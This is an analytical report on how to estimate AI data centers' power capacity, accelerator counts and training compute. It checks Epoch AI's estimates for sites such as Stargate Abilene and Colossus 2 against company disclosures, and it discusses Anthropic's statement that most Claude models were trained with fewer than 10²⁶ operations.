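The largest error was higher before Epoch AI tuned the cooling model, partly to fit the same reference values. Models are usually more accurate on the cases used to tune them, so the range of 77% to 118% is probably too narrow for new sites. In its notes on how long data centers take to reach a gigawatt, Epoch AI gives a wider range, with differences of up to a factor of 1.5, which may be the result from before the tuning.

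Based on a further analysis, Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site estimated at 500 MW, that range is 357 to 700 MW. The 80% figure is the better guide for a single site because it applies to any IT power estimate, not just the cases used for tuning. It also means that about 20 of the roughly 100 sites in the database are probably off by more than a factor of 1.4.

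### Six estimates for one building in Abilene

Analysts can reduce the error by combining several kinds of evidence. Epoch AI has six sources for the power capacity of Stargate Abilene, including direct reports and its own cooling and accelerator models. Their figures range from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, which would be 1,112 to 1,520 MW for all eight buildings.

Epoch AI chose 147 MW per building, which it considered the most trustworthy and consistent estimate. This is well below the midpoint of the range, 165 MW, but close to the developer's own figure. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) reports that the developer, Crusoe, gave 103 MW of IT power per building, which is equivalent to 144 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4. A low choice also makes sense because spare chillers and transformers tend to inflate equipment-based estimates.

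Figures from Oracle, which owns the accelerators, later supported the choice. On September 10, 2026, Oracle's Clay Magouyrk told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, totaling 618 MW. That is exactly 103 MW per building. If 103 MW is right, the highest of the six estimates was about 30% too high and the lowest about 4% too low.

Oracle's figure matches the database exactly, but Epoch AI was already using Crusoe's number, so the match shows only that Oracle and Crusoe agree about the site. The spread of the six sources better indicates how far off an analyst who had only one of them might be.

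### Colossus 2 and the claim of a gigawatt

Epoch AI published an estimate for Colossus 2 that contradicted the owner, who later gave investors detailed figures. In a satellite image from September 8, 2025, Epoch AI counted 121 air-cooled chillers, enough to support about 200 MW. By October 19, the batteries looked complete and the gas turbines across the state line looked connected. Epoch AI estimates that the first cluster started around that date.

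In January 2026, Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 was running and was the first gigawatt-scale AI training cluster. Komersant's *Musk's company is the first in the world* reported that he expected the site to reach 1.5 GW by April. Epoch AI published a satellite image that suggested only about 350 MW of cooling, according to Tom's Hardware. In an image from January 13, Epoch AI saw one array of large dry coolers nearly complete and two more apparently under construction.

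Ordinary model error can't explain a gap that large. Even at the top of the model's stated range, which is twice the estimate, the site would have had only 700 MW of cooling. Musk's figure could describe installed power only if the analysts had missed a great deal of equipment.

SpaceX, which had acquired xAI in February, gave its own figures when it prepared to sell shares to the public. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft prospectus dated June 1, describes the clusters separately:

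| Cluster | Accelerators | "Compute power" | Time to bring online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus, first cluster | About 100,000 H100s | About 130 MW | 122 days |
| Colossus 2, first cluster | About 110,000 GB200s | About 210 MW | 91 days |
| Colossus 2, second cluster | 110,000 GB300s | 220 MW | 64 days |
| Colossus 2, next phase | At least 220,000 GB300s | Over 400 MW | Expected, not yet fully operational |

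The two clusters that SpaceX had brought online at Colossus 2 therefore had a combined 430 MW of compute power nearly five months after Musk's announcement. With Epoch AI's allowances for networking, cooling and other overheads, that comes to 490 MW of IT power and 686 MW of facility power. By SpaceX's own account, then, the site had less than a gigawatt installed in January under all of these measures. Tom's Hardware reported that the advertised gigawatt was based on 550,000 Nvidia Blackwell accelerators, but the two clusters had 220,000, and the next phase would bring the total to at least 440,000.

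Musk's claim is easier to defend as a description of the site's planned power than of its installed power, which Epoch AI was estimating. In its glossary, SpaceX defines "gigawatt-scale" to include facilities "designed to generate, transmit, or consume" about a gigawatt or more, so a site can meet that definition before anyone has installed the equipment.

SpaceX states in its prospectus that the two Colossus sites "collectively provide approximately 1.0 gigawatt of compute power", but the three clusters already online add up to only 560 MW. The first site has grown since its first cluster, which explains part of the difference. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) estimates 340 MW of IT power there, or about 300 MW for the servers alone, which would raise the total to about 730 MW. The rest could be part of the next phase, or SpaceX may have used a broader definition for the total. The prospectus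 is still better evidence than a social media post, because US law makes a company liable for false statements in a prospectus.

The figures for individual clusters are specific enough to test estimates for other sites. At 210 MW for 110,000 GB200s, the 50,000 that Epoch AI expects in one Abilene building would need about 95 MW for their servers and 109 MW of IT power in total. The total is within 6% of the 103 MW Crusoe reported.

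### Independent readings and company figures

Epoch AI now calculates its main figures for Colossus 2 by multiplying those in the prospectus by its usual factor of 1.14. It uses satellite images mainly to determine when each cluster came online. The table compares the main figures with Epoch AI's separate estimates based on equipment.

| Date | IT power based on SpaceX's figures | Estimate from equipment |
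|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 210 × 1.14 = 239 MW | Chillers for about 200 MW, seen in September |
| January 2026 | 239 MW | About 350 MW of cooling |
| April 2026 | 430 × 1.14 = 490 MW | Cooling consistent with 490 MW |
| June 2026 | 830 × 1.14 = 946 MW | Cooling for about 850 MW, turbines for about 900 MW |

If SpaceX's numbers are correct, satellite images alone would have given a figure about 16% too low in fall 2025 and 10% too low in June 2026. Some of the fall difference may be real growth, since the chillers were counted six weeks before the date Epoch AI gives for the first cluster. The January figure of 350 MW of cooling also fits, because with a cooling overhead of 1.1 it would support about 318 MW of IT power, which is more than the first cluster needed but less than the two needed together. SpaceX was probably installing cooling for the second cluster before its computers were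 running.

Only the January estimate was clearly made without hindsight, because the press reported it months before the prospectus. Epoch AI updated its October entry afterward to cite the filing. In June, its analysts already knew the number they were trying to confirm. The 946 MW also includes the next phase, which SpaceX had only said it expected. Epoch AI counted that phase as finished because the cooling and turbines looked sufficient.

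SpaceX's later statements support that decision. On an August webcast, SpaceX (2026) told investors that its "nameplate compute" had risen from 1 GW at the end of March to 1.4 GW at the end of June. The 400 MW increase matches the size of the next phase. Epoch AI's estimates for the two Colossus sites in June add up to 1,286 MW, about 8% less than SpaceX's total, which covers the whole company and may include smaller sites.

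Epoch AI's estimates then fell behind SpaceX's reported capacity. SpaceX reported 1.7 GW for September 30, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026). Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on November 6, still listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW. With 340 MW for the first Colossus, the combined estimate was 24% below SpaceX's figure.

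At the end of November, Epoch AI raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW, which made it the largest known AI data center. The 300 MW increase equals the growth SpaceX reported for the third quarter, so the new figure may also come from the company. SpaceX's capacity was probably already higher, since its chief financial officer said in October that the total would approach 2 GW by the end of that month. When a site grows this quickly, an estimate that was accurate in June can be hundreds of megawatts too low by fall.

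### Five forecasts of a gigawatt

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 4, 2025) named five sites that would likely pass 1 GW of facility power during 2026 and gave a month for each. The dates came from construction progress and the schedules in permit applications.

Epoch AI's current timelines mostly give IT power, so checking the forecasts requires a conversion. The table uses Epoch's default peak PUE of 1.2 for the sites used by Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, and 1.4 for Colossus 2 and Abilene.

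| Site | Forecast for passing 1 GW | Facility power in that month | First estimate above 1 GW | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, New Carlisle | January 2026 | 751 MW | March (1,092 MW) | 2 months |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 335 MW | June (1,324 MW) | 4 months |
| Microsoft, Fayetteville | March 2026, "borderline" | 385 MW | None (763 MW since June) | Not reached |
| Meta, Prometheus | May 2026 | 442 MW | None (811 MW at the end of November) | At least 7 months |
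| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | 577 MW | November (1,154 MW) | 4 months |

By early December, three of the five sites had passed a gigawatt, all later than Epoch AI had forecast. In the months it had forecast for that milestone, the five sites averaged about 500 MW, half of what it had expected. The results don't depend much on the choice of peak PUE. At a peak PUE of 1.4, Fayetteville would have 890 MW and Prometheus 946 MW, both still short of a gigawatt.

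Most of these outcomes are Epoch AI's own estimates, so the evidence for them varies. Colossus 2 has the best evidence, which comes from SpaceX's statements to investors. Oracle confirmed six buildings at Abilene in September, or about 865 MW of facility power. Epoch AI assumes that the remaining two started around November 1, based on how long an earlier building took. Either one would bring the site to about 1,009 MW. Epoch AI also inferred the March date for New Carlisle from the pace of earlier buildings, so the delay there could easily be a month longer or shorter.

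Fayetteville is the only site where the forecast seems to have been wrong about size as well as timing. Epoch AI now estimates 636 MW of IT power in four buildings and projects no further growth. Two more buildings are under construction on the campus, but Epoch AI doesn't know whether they are for Microsoft. If they are, the site could still pass a gigawatt.

Epoch AI's forecast of Colossus 2's size was more accurate than its forecast of the date. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to be the most powerful AI data center of 2026, with computing power equal to 1.4 million H100s. At the end of November 2026, it estimated the site's computing power at 1.475 million H100s, more than any other site in the database.

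### Why the forecasts were too early

Part of the bias comes from how Epoch AI defines the dates. In its notes on construction timelines, each milestone is the earliest point at which it expects a site to have reached the threshold. A forecast of the earliest possible date will usually be too early, and the most likely date is some months later.

The forecast for Colossus 2 also followed the schedule of its owner, xAI, which planned to reach a gigawatt within 12 months of starting construction. By Epoch AI's dates, reaching a gigawatt took about 15.5 months from the first land clearing. That was still fast compared with other sites, which Epoch AI had expected to take up to 3.6 years.

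Buildings can also look finished well before their computers are running. At Abilene, Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete from above on March 24, 2026, although fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the first two. Oracle wrote on April 22 that 200 MW was operational, which matched only the first two buildings. Epoch AI therefore dated the start of operations at Buildings 3 and 4 to late May, two months after they looked complete.

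Power was the main obstacle at Prometheus, where Meta houses many of its accelerators in large weatherproof tents. According to Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* (2026), infrared drone video from August 31 showed warm roof vents on four of the six tents in the southern group. That is 67% of the tents, close to the share of turbine capacity running at the adjacent power plant, which was about 69%. Twelve more tents to the north looked complete but weren't yet connected to their power plants.

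This kind of delay can affect estimates of current power too. *Map & projects*, a copy of Epoch AI's table on another website, lists Prometheus at 631 MW. The copy's other values suggest that it dates from around June 2026. Epoch AI now gives 368 MW for the period from January to late August. The older figure is 1.7 times the current one, though Epoch AI expects most of its estimates to be correct within a factor of 1.4. The older figure probably included some tents that did not yet have power, an error that even an accurate cooling model would not have prevented.

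Longer-range forecasts can also be wrong because companies change their plans. OpenAI planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but decided to put that capacity elsewhere, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. Microsoft then agreed with Crusoe on a 900 MW site next door. An analyst who had correctly forecast more construction around Abilene would have attributed it to the wrong company. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin has also been delayed. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected it to be fully operational by September 2027, but now projects the second quarter of 2028.

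Epoch AI's current schedule has Prometheus reaching one gigawatt in July 2027, 14 months later than originally forecast, assuming a peak PUE of 1.2. With a peak PUE of 1.4, it would reach one gigawatt in January 2027. The schedule depends on three more buildings that another company, Vantage, is constructing at intervals of about three months.

Epoch AI has started to allow more time between a finished roof and a working data center. For Buildings 17 and 18 at New Carlisle, it added four months to its usual five because the cooling units beside them were incomplete and engineers still had to test the systems. For the next 14 buildings there, it estimated an operating date of March 2028 using the pace of the first 16 instead of roof completion. The first 16 had taken a year and ten months to go from a similar stage to operation.

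## From megawatts to a number of accelerators

To turn a site's IT power into a number of accelerators, analysts divide it by the power each accelerator needs. That is more than the chip itself draws, because the rest of the computing equipment needs power too. Epoch AI allows for this equipment with two multipliers:

chip quantity = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the accelerator's thermal design power, roughly the most it can draw continuously. Server overhead is the power of a whole AI server divided by the power of its accelerators. IT overhead is the power of all the computing equipment divided by the power of the AI servers, so it covers storage and the switches between racks.

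Epoch AI sets the IT overhead at 1.14 for every chip type, based on expert advice and a reference design for Nvidia's GB200 rack. It calculates the server overhead for Nvidia accelerators from data sheets. For other accelerators, it uses a combined ratio of 1.74 for the two overheads, which also comes from the GB200 rack.

### The calculation for Nvidia's GB300

A GB300 rack holds 72 B300 GPUs, and SemiAnalysis lists the chip power of each as 1,400 watts. The server maker Lenovo rates its version of the rack at 135 kilowatts, which gives the server overhead:

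135,000 W ÷ (72 × 1,400 W) = 1.34

1,400 W × 1.34 × 1.14 ≈ 2,140 W of IT power per GPU

100 MW ÷ 2,140 W ≈ 46,700 GPUs

Lenovo warns that some workloads push the rack to 155 kilowatts. A data center designed for that peak could power only about 40,700 GPUs with 100 MW. Epoch AI uses 2,258 watts per B300, which gives 44,300 GPUs for the same 100 MW. SpaceX's prospectus supports that figure, since 220 MW for 110,000 GB300s is 2,000 watts per GPU for the servers, or 2,280 with the IT overhead.

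Figures from the cloud company CoreWeave allow a test of Epoch AI's formula on an older generation of GPUs. CoreWeave reported adding 197,000 GPUs and 290 MW in 2024, or 1,472 watts per GPU. Epoch AI believes nearly all of these were H100s and H200s, for which its formula gives 1,454 watts, 1% less.

In the same test, the combined factor of 1.74 would give a GPU count about 21% too high. An H100 has a chip power of 700 watts, so the factor would put its total at 1,218 watts, which is too low. Older servers evidently use more power on parts other than the GPUs. Applying the factor to Google's and Amazon's servers assumes that they resemble a GB200 rack.

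### H100-equivalents and errors of a factor of two

A count of accelerators means little without their type, because a new one can do many times the work of an old one. Epoch AI therefore converts counts into H100-equivalents, using each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers:

H100-equivalents = chip quantity × peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The divisor is the H100's peak performance. As far as Epoch AI knows, most of the largest training runs use 8-bit numbers. The unit is based on specifications, so it can miss real improvements. For example, a GB300 counts the same as a GB200, although SemiAnalysis notes that the GB300 has more memory and is faster at 4-bit arithmetic.

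Data sheets make it easy to overstate an accelerator's speed by a factor of two. Nvidia's accelerators can run at up to twice their normal rate by skipping zeros when these occur in a regular pattern among the values they multiply. Most jobs don't use this technique, called sparsity, but data sheets often give the doubled rate. The H100's listed rate is 3.958 × 10¹⁵, twice the divisor above. For the GB300, Nvidia lists 720 × 10¹⁵ operations per second per rack, or 10 × 10¹⁵ per GPU. Halving that gives 5 × 10¹⁵, so a B300 equals 2.53 H100s, not the 5.05 an analyst would get by using the listed rate.

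Only ratings that assume sparsity should be halved. In its data sheet for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, Nvidia gives one inference rating with sparsity but the 8-bit rating without it. A Rubin GPU's 8-bit rating of 17.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second therefore makes it equal to 8.8 H100s. Halving the rating would wrongly give 4.4.

GPU counts can also be ambiguous. A GB200 "superchip" is a module with two B200 GPUs and one CPU, so a rack of 72 GPUs contains 36 superchips. Epoch AI finds that when industry sources mention 50,000 GB200s, they usually mean 50,000 GPUs, but they could mean 50,000 superchips, which contain 100,000 GPUs.

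Each Blackwell GPU consists of two pieces of silicon, called dies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was counting dies when he said that the company had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs. Epoch AI counts the same shipments as three million GPUs. Nvidia also planned to count dies in the names of its Rubin racks, which would have turned "NVL72" into "NVL144", but according to Lockwood, Nvidia was using "NVL72" again at a trade show in 2026.

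These ambiguities compound. "100,000 GB300s" could mean 50,000 GPUs if someone counted dies, or 200,000 if someone counted superchips. Once the sparsity error is included, the result could be anywhere from 126,000 to just over a million H100-equivalents.

### Why the chip type matters more than the power

The table compares the computing power different accelerators provide per megawatt of IT power. The H100 row uses CoreWeave's figures, and the B200 and B300 rows use Epoch AI's power estimates. The TPU v7 row is based on Anthropic's Lake Mariner site, for which Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists 125,600 of these chips on 210 MW. The Trainium2 row is based on the first seven buildings at New Carlisle.

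| Accelerator | IT power per chip | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,472 W | 1.00 | 680 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,080 W | 2.53 | 1,210 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2,258 W | 2.53 | 1,120 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2,500 W | 8.84 | 3,540 |
| Google TPU v7 | 1,672 W | 2.33 | 1,400 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 884 W | 0.67 | 750 |

The Rubin row relies on Nvidia's figure of 40,000 GPUs for a 100 MW site of its own design. If the 100 MW includes cooling, Rubin provides more computing power per megawatt of IT power than the row shows. A newer chip isn't always better on this measure, since the B300 uses more power than the B200 for the same 8-bit rating. But the best chip in the table provides about five times as much computing power per megawatt as the H100, a much larger difference than the error in the power estimate, which is usually within a factor of 1.4.

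Analysts can estimate the power of Google's Omaha data center from its cooling towers, but the site's computing capacity per megawatt can change over time. Epoch AI estimates that it has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW in 2026 and projects 904,000 on 395 MW in 2028, a 2.7-fold increase from 840 to 2,290 H100-equivalents per megawatt. The ratio varies even more between individual buildings.

| Omaha building | Start of operation | IT power | H100-equivalents | Per MW |
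|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 | 510 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 | 610 |
| 3 | June 2026 | 79 MW | 111,000 | 1,410 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 79 MW | 304,000 | 3,850 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 79 MW | 401,000 | 5,080 |

Building 5 would have ten times the computing power of Building 1 on the same electricity. Building 3's computing power per megawatt is close to the TPU v7 rate in the table above, but Buildings 4 and 5 would need much more efficient chips. The projection for Building 4 is plausible, since Rubin already offers nearly as much computing power per megawatt. Building 5 would need more than 40% more per megawatt than Rubin offers.

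Two other Google sites nearby also have an estimated 237 MW. Epoch AI's *Google Papillion* puts that site at 101,000 H100-equivalents, because it assumes older TPUs, and Epoch AI's *Google Council Bluffs (East)* gives 339,000. Part of this gap comes from the method. By Epoch AI's dates, the first building at Council Bluffs and the second at Omaha started on the same day in November 2024 with 79 MW each, but the database gives them 68,000 and 48,000 H100-equivalents. The third buildings at the two sites started a week apart in summer 2026, with 160,000 at Council Bluffs and 111,000 at Omaha. The Council Bluffs entry is a month older, so Epoch AI may have changed its assumptions about TPUs in between. A difference of more than 40% for the same owner, date and power is as large as the usual error in the power estimate.

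The estimate for a Chinese site changed even more abruptly. In November 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate of the computing power at Huawei's data center in Wuhu from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, while its power estimate barely moved, from 199 to 197 MW. Epoch AI had replaced most of the Ascend 910C chips in its model with a mixture of older, newer and imported ones. The estimated number of accelerators therefore rose from about 101,000 to 173,000, even though their estimated combined computing power fell by 45%.

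### Inferring the chip from its owner

If a company hasn't said which accelerators are in a building, Epoch AI looks up which chips the owner was acquiring one quarter before the building started operating. For a Microsoft building that opened by the second quarter of 2025, it assumes Nvidia B200s. For a Google building that opened in the first quarter of 2026, it assumes a mix of TPU v6e and v7. This method doesn't work if the owner is unknown.

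The one-quarter lag allows for delivery and installation, but the actual lag varies. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave's shortened from about a quarter in early 2025 to about five weeks by the end of the year. For a company this fast, assuming a one-quarter lag can lead to attributing the previous generation of chips to a new building. Mistaking a B300 for a B200 would hardly matter, but mistaking a Rubin for a B300 would change the estimated computing power by a factor of three.

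The ownership data are best for companies that buy from Nvidia, because Nvidia reports its revenue and has disclosed total shipments. Epoch AI's revenue model estimates 4.3 million Hopper GPUs through October 2025, compared with the four million Nvidia disclosed, and 2.54 million Blackwells, compared with three million. The split among buyers is less certain. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025, Meta for 13%, and Amazon and Google for 9% each. It also assumes that the big American cloud companies buy the same mix of GPU generations as Nvidia's other customers outside China, so an estimate for one building depends on a market-wide average.

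Epoch AI estimates xAI's chip holdings from xAI's data centers, so using those holdings to work out what the data centers contain would be circular. Epoch AI says it uses only the independent parts of the ownership data for this purpose.

### TPUs and Trainium

Epoch AI has no shipment figures for Google's TPUs, so it estimates their number from Broadcom's revenue. The result depends heavily on which TPUs Google was buying. Epoch AI estimates that Google spent about $12 billion to $13 billion on them in 2025. At its median prices, $12 billion would buy 2.9 million of the v6e, at $4,100 each, or one million of the v7, at $12,000 each. The prices are also uncertain. Epoch AI's range for the v7 is $9,800 to $14,700, and one research firm put the price at $8,000.

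The assumed mix of TPU generations can greatly affect estimates of computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, Epoch AI revised its model in January 2026, after advice from experts, so that newer TPUs replaced older ones sooner. The estimated number of TPUs rose by 5%, while their estimated combined computing power rose by 36%.

According to Epoch AI, TPU production tends to switch quickly from one generation to the next, so a building's opening date helps a little in identifying which TPUs it contains, more than it would for Nvidia GPUs. But Google orders two kinds of TPU at the same time, cheaper ones for running models and larger ones for training, so a building that opened in 2025 could contain the v6e, the v5p or both. It could also contain Nvidia GPUs, which Google buys in large numbers.

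In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the top of most 90% ranges is about twice the bottom, and Epoch AI is least confident in its figures for Amazon's Trainium. Amazon disclosed in February 2026 that it had "landed" 1.4 million Trainium2 chips. A month earlier, Epoch AI had published an estimate of 2.5 million, 1.8 times as many. It based that estimate on the two large Trainium sites it could observe, in Indiana and Mississippi, and a guess at their share of Amazon's total. A more formal version of this calculation gives a median of 1.9 million and a 90% range of 1.3 to 2.7 million, so Amazon's figure is near the bottom of the range.

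The estimate for one of those sites looks much more accurate. In October 2025, the chief executive of Amazon's cloud division said that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. Epoch AI matched this statement to the first seven buildings at New Carlisle, which it estimates at 398 MW and 300,000 H100-equivalents. At about 1.5 Trainium2 chips per H100, that is 450,000 chips, about 10% below the stated figure. Extrapolating from the observed sites to the company's total was probably the weaker step.

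Projections of computing power from Trainium3 chips depend on how energy efficiency is measured. Amazon's *Trainium3 UltraServers Now Available* (2025) advertises servers with four times the energy efficiency of the previous generation. Epoch AI's projection for the next 14 buildings at New Carlisle assumes Trainium3 but implies only 1.4 times as much computing power per megawatt as the first seven. At four times, the expansion would have about 2.7 million H100-equivalents instead of 928,000. The lower figure is more credible as a measure of peak performance. By Amazon's specifications, a Trainium3 chip has a peak 8-bit rate equal to about 1.3 H100s, roughly twice that of Trainium2, so it would have to use half as much power as Trainium2 to be four times as efficient. Amazon may be comparing performance on real workloads instead of peak rates.

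A data center's owner is also becoming a less reliable guide to which chips are inside. Anthropic has ordered $21 billion of TPUs through Broadcom, according to Epoch AI, so a TPU no longer has to belong to Google. An analyst can't assume that a new Amazon building contains Amazon's chips. Converge Digest's *Amazon Q1 2026* reported that Amazon deployed more than 2.1 million AI chips in a year, more than half of them Trainium, and was preparing to add over a million Nvidia GPUs from 2026.

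### Half-filled halls and ordinary servers

The formula assumes that all the IT power serves accelerators and the equipment that supports them. But a company may install cooling and electrical equipment for a whole building before it fills the racks. If only half of the racks are filled, the formula gives twice the real number. Owners have a strong reason to fill the rest quickly, because 50,000 GPUs waiting to be installed would tie up $1.5 billion at $30,000 each, the low end of Epoch AI's price range. CoreWeave said it installed more than 50,000 GPUs within weeks of getting access to the necessary buildings.

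Cooling can provide a rough check on how much of a building's capacity is in use. In January 2026, water vapor was rising from five of the seven cooling towers at each of the two finished buildings in Council Bluffs, which Epoch AI took as a sign that they were running close to full capacity. Average metered draw is typically 60–80% of capacity, so an analyst who put it into the formula in place of capacity would miss 20–40% of the accelerators even in a full building.

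Ordinary servers can permanently use some of the power that would otherwise go to accelerators. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis that Google's sites around Columbus, Ohio, have over a gigawatt of computing capacity, of which AI uses only about 500 MW. Epoch AI seems to count no ordinary servers in Omaha, since its figures give Building 3 as much computing power per megawatt as a site full of TPU v7s. If AI's share of capacity were the same in Omaha as in Columbus, the figure of 199,000 H100-equivalents there would fall to about 100,000. This problem is smaller at a site such as Colossus 2, which xAI built for AI alone.

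### A range for one site

Suppose a new data center has an estimated 300 MW of IT power and its owner buys B300s. At 2,258 watts each, the central estimate is about 133,000 GPUs.

The power estimate has an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4. The power per GPU is uncertain by roughly 10%: Epoch AI's figures for the last two buildings at Abilene imply 2,044 watts, and Lenovo's peak rating implies about 2,450. If the two errors are independent, they partly cancel, and analysts can combine them by adding the squares of their logarithms:

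√((ln 1.4)² + (ln 1.1)²) ≈ 0.35, and e^0.35 ≈ 1.42

133,000 ÷ 1.42 ≈ 94,000 GPUs

133,000 × 1.42 ≈ 189,000 GPUs

Nearly all of the spread in this range comes from the power estimate. The range assumes that the building is full and has no ordinary servers; empty space or ordinary servers would lower the count. If accelerators and their supporting equipment use half of the power, the range falls to 47,000–94,000.

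A mistake about the GPU generation would hardly change the estimated number of GPUs. With Rubins at 2,500 watts each, the central estimate would be 120,000 instead of 133,000. But the estimate of the site's computing power would more than triple, from 336,000 to about 1.06 million H100-equivalents.

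## From accelerators to training compute

An accelerator count gives a site's performance, which is the number of operations it can carry out per second. Training compute is the total number of operations that went into one model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Getting from the first to the second takes three more inputs:

training compute = peak performance × utilization × share of the site used × duration

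Buildings, permits and cooling equipment are evidence only of a site's peak performance. Analysts have to assume the other inputs unless the company discloses them, so they usually calculate the most a site could do if its owner used all of it for one job.

### A ceiling for Colossus 2

Epoch AI puts the peak performance of Colossus 2 in June 2026 at 2.2 × 10²¹ operations per second. That corresponds to 440,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, the total in SpaceX's prospectus, at 5 × 10¹⁵ each. If one training run used all of them for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) at 35% utilization, the total would be:

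2.2 × 10²¹ × 0.35 × 1 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP

At the same rate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 36 hours.

The 35% is only an illustrative assumption. Accelerators spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, and a long run also loses time when hardware fails. The size of these losses depends on engineering inside the company. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that engineers have to keep improving their software just to hold utilization steady, because chips get faster and companies split each job among more of them. A company can therefore improve its software a lot without raising its utilization, and its utilization may fall for a while after it moves to new hardware.

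The number format affects the estimate as much as utilization does. Epoch AI's performance figure is for 8-bit numbers, but Blackwell GPUs run at about half that speed on 16-bit numbers, which are more precise. Each row of the table repeats the calculation above with the named inputs changed.

| Assumptions for Colossus 2 | Total | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 35% utilization, whole site, 90 days, 8-bit | 6.0 × 10²⁷ | 1.5 days |
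| 20% utilization | 3.4 × 10²⁷ | 2.6 days |
| 50% utilization | 8.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.1 days |
| A quarter of the site | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 6.0 days |
| 30 days | 2.0 × 10²⁷ | 1.5 days |
| 16-bit numbers | 3.0 × 10²⁷ | 3.0 days |
| 20% utilization, a quarter of the site, 30 days | 2.9 × 10²⁶ | 10.5 days |
| 50% utilization, 180 days | 1.7 × 10²⁸ | 1.1 days |

The values in the last two rows differ by a factor of 60, far more than the usual error in estimating a site's power. Even the lower value is almost three times 10²⁶.

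The calculation also assumes that the whole site was ready on the first day. On April 6, Colossus 2 had half its June capacity. A 90-day run that started then and expanded onto the new accelerators on June 15 would have reached about 3.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

### Claude's much smaller training runs

AI companies usually keep their models' training compute secret, so observers can rarely compare a ceiling with a real figure. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, some of these models set new performance records.

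The ceiling for Colossus 2 is 60 times 10²⁶ FLOP, but Anthropic started using that site only in June, so a fairer comparison is with all the compute Anthropic was using at the start of the year. Epoch AI estimates this at 1.19 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 842,000 to 1,717,000. At 35% utilization, the central estimate gives 6.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would have needed less than 2% of that compute.

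A cost estimate leads to a similar conclusion. At 35% utilization, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 40 million H100-hours. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Anthropic paid around $1.95 per H100-equivalent per hour in 2024. At that price, the run would cost about $78 million. Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) puts Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion. The run would be less than 1% of that, or less than 2% if it used 16-bit numbers. Rental prices have changed since 2024, but they would have to be many times higher for one such run to take up much of the bill.

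Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A model first learns to predict text in pretraining, then attempts tasks and learns from scores on its attempts in reinforcement learning.

With the word "most", the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶ operations, as Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply to backslashN. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next big pretraining run, which it has delayed to January 2027, might use 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations in 16-bit. Colossus 2 at its June size could do that in about 45 days.

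It is also somewhat unclear what belongs in the total. A company can continue training an older model, or train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Nesov suspects that Anthropic has done both. If a company counts only the operations in the final model's run, it leaves out the compute that produced the larger model.

Outsiders can overestimate training compute, as Nesov did at first. Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models each took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the work of about 50,000 H100s running in 8-bit. After Kaplan's statement, Nesov lowered this to about 25,000 H100s running in 16-bit. Half as many chips at half the speed perform a quarter of the operations in the same time, or about 7.5 × 10²⁵. An analyst watching the building could not have distinguished 8-bit from 16-bit training.

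Anthropic reported the 10²⁶ figure itself. McCandlish said publishing it had a competitive downside, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家. Anthropic's compute providers could in principle check the figure against their usage logs, but a company that trains in its own data centers has no outside provider that could do this.

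### How AI companies divide their compute

Actual training runs fall below the ceilings mostly because companies also use their accelerators for other work, the largest part of which is serving users. Based on reported figures, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between running models for users and research and development (R&D), which includes training. R&D had a larger share in 2024.

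Anthropic leans more toward R&D. Epoch AI puts its 2025 compute spending at $4.1 billion for R&D and $2.7 billion for serving users, a split of 60 to 40. The first number comes from press reports and the second from Anthropic's reported revenue and profit margin. Downing reported from Anthropic's stock market filing that the company estimated less than a third of its compute bill in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. The two years aren't strictly comparable, because the 2025 figures were projections reported in the press and may use different definitions.

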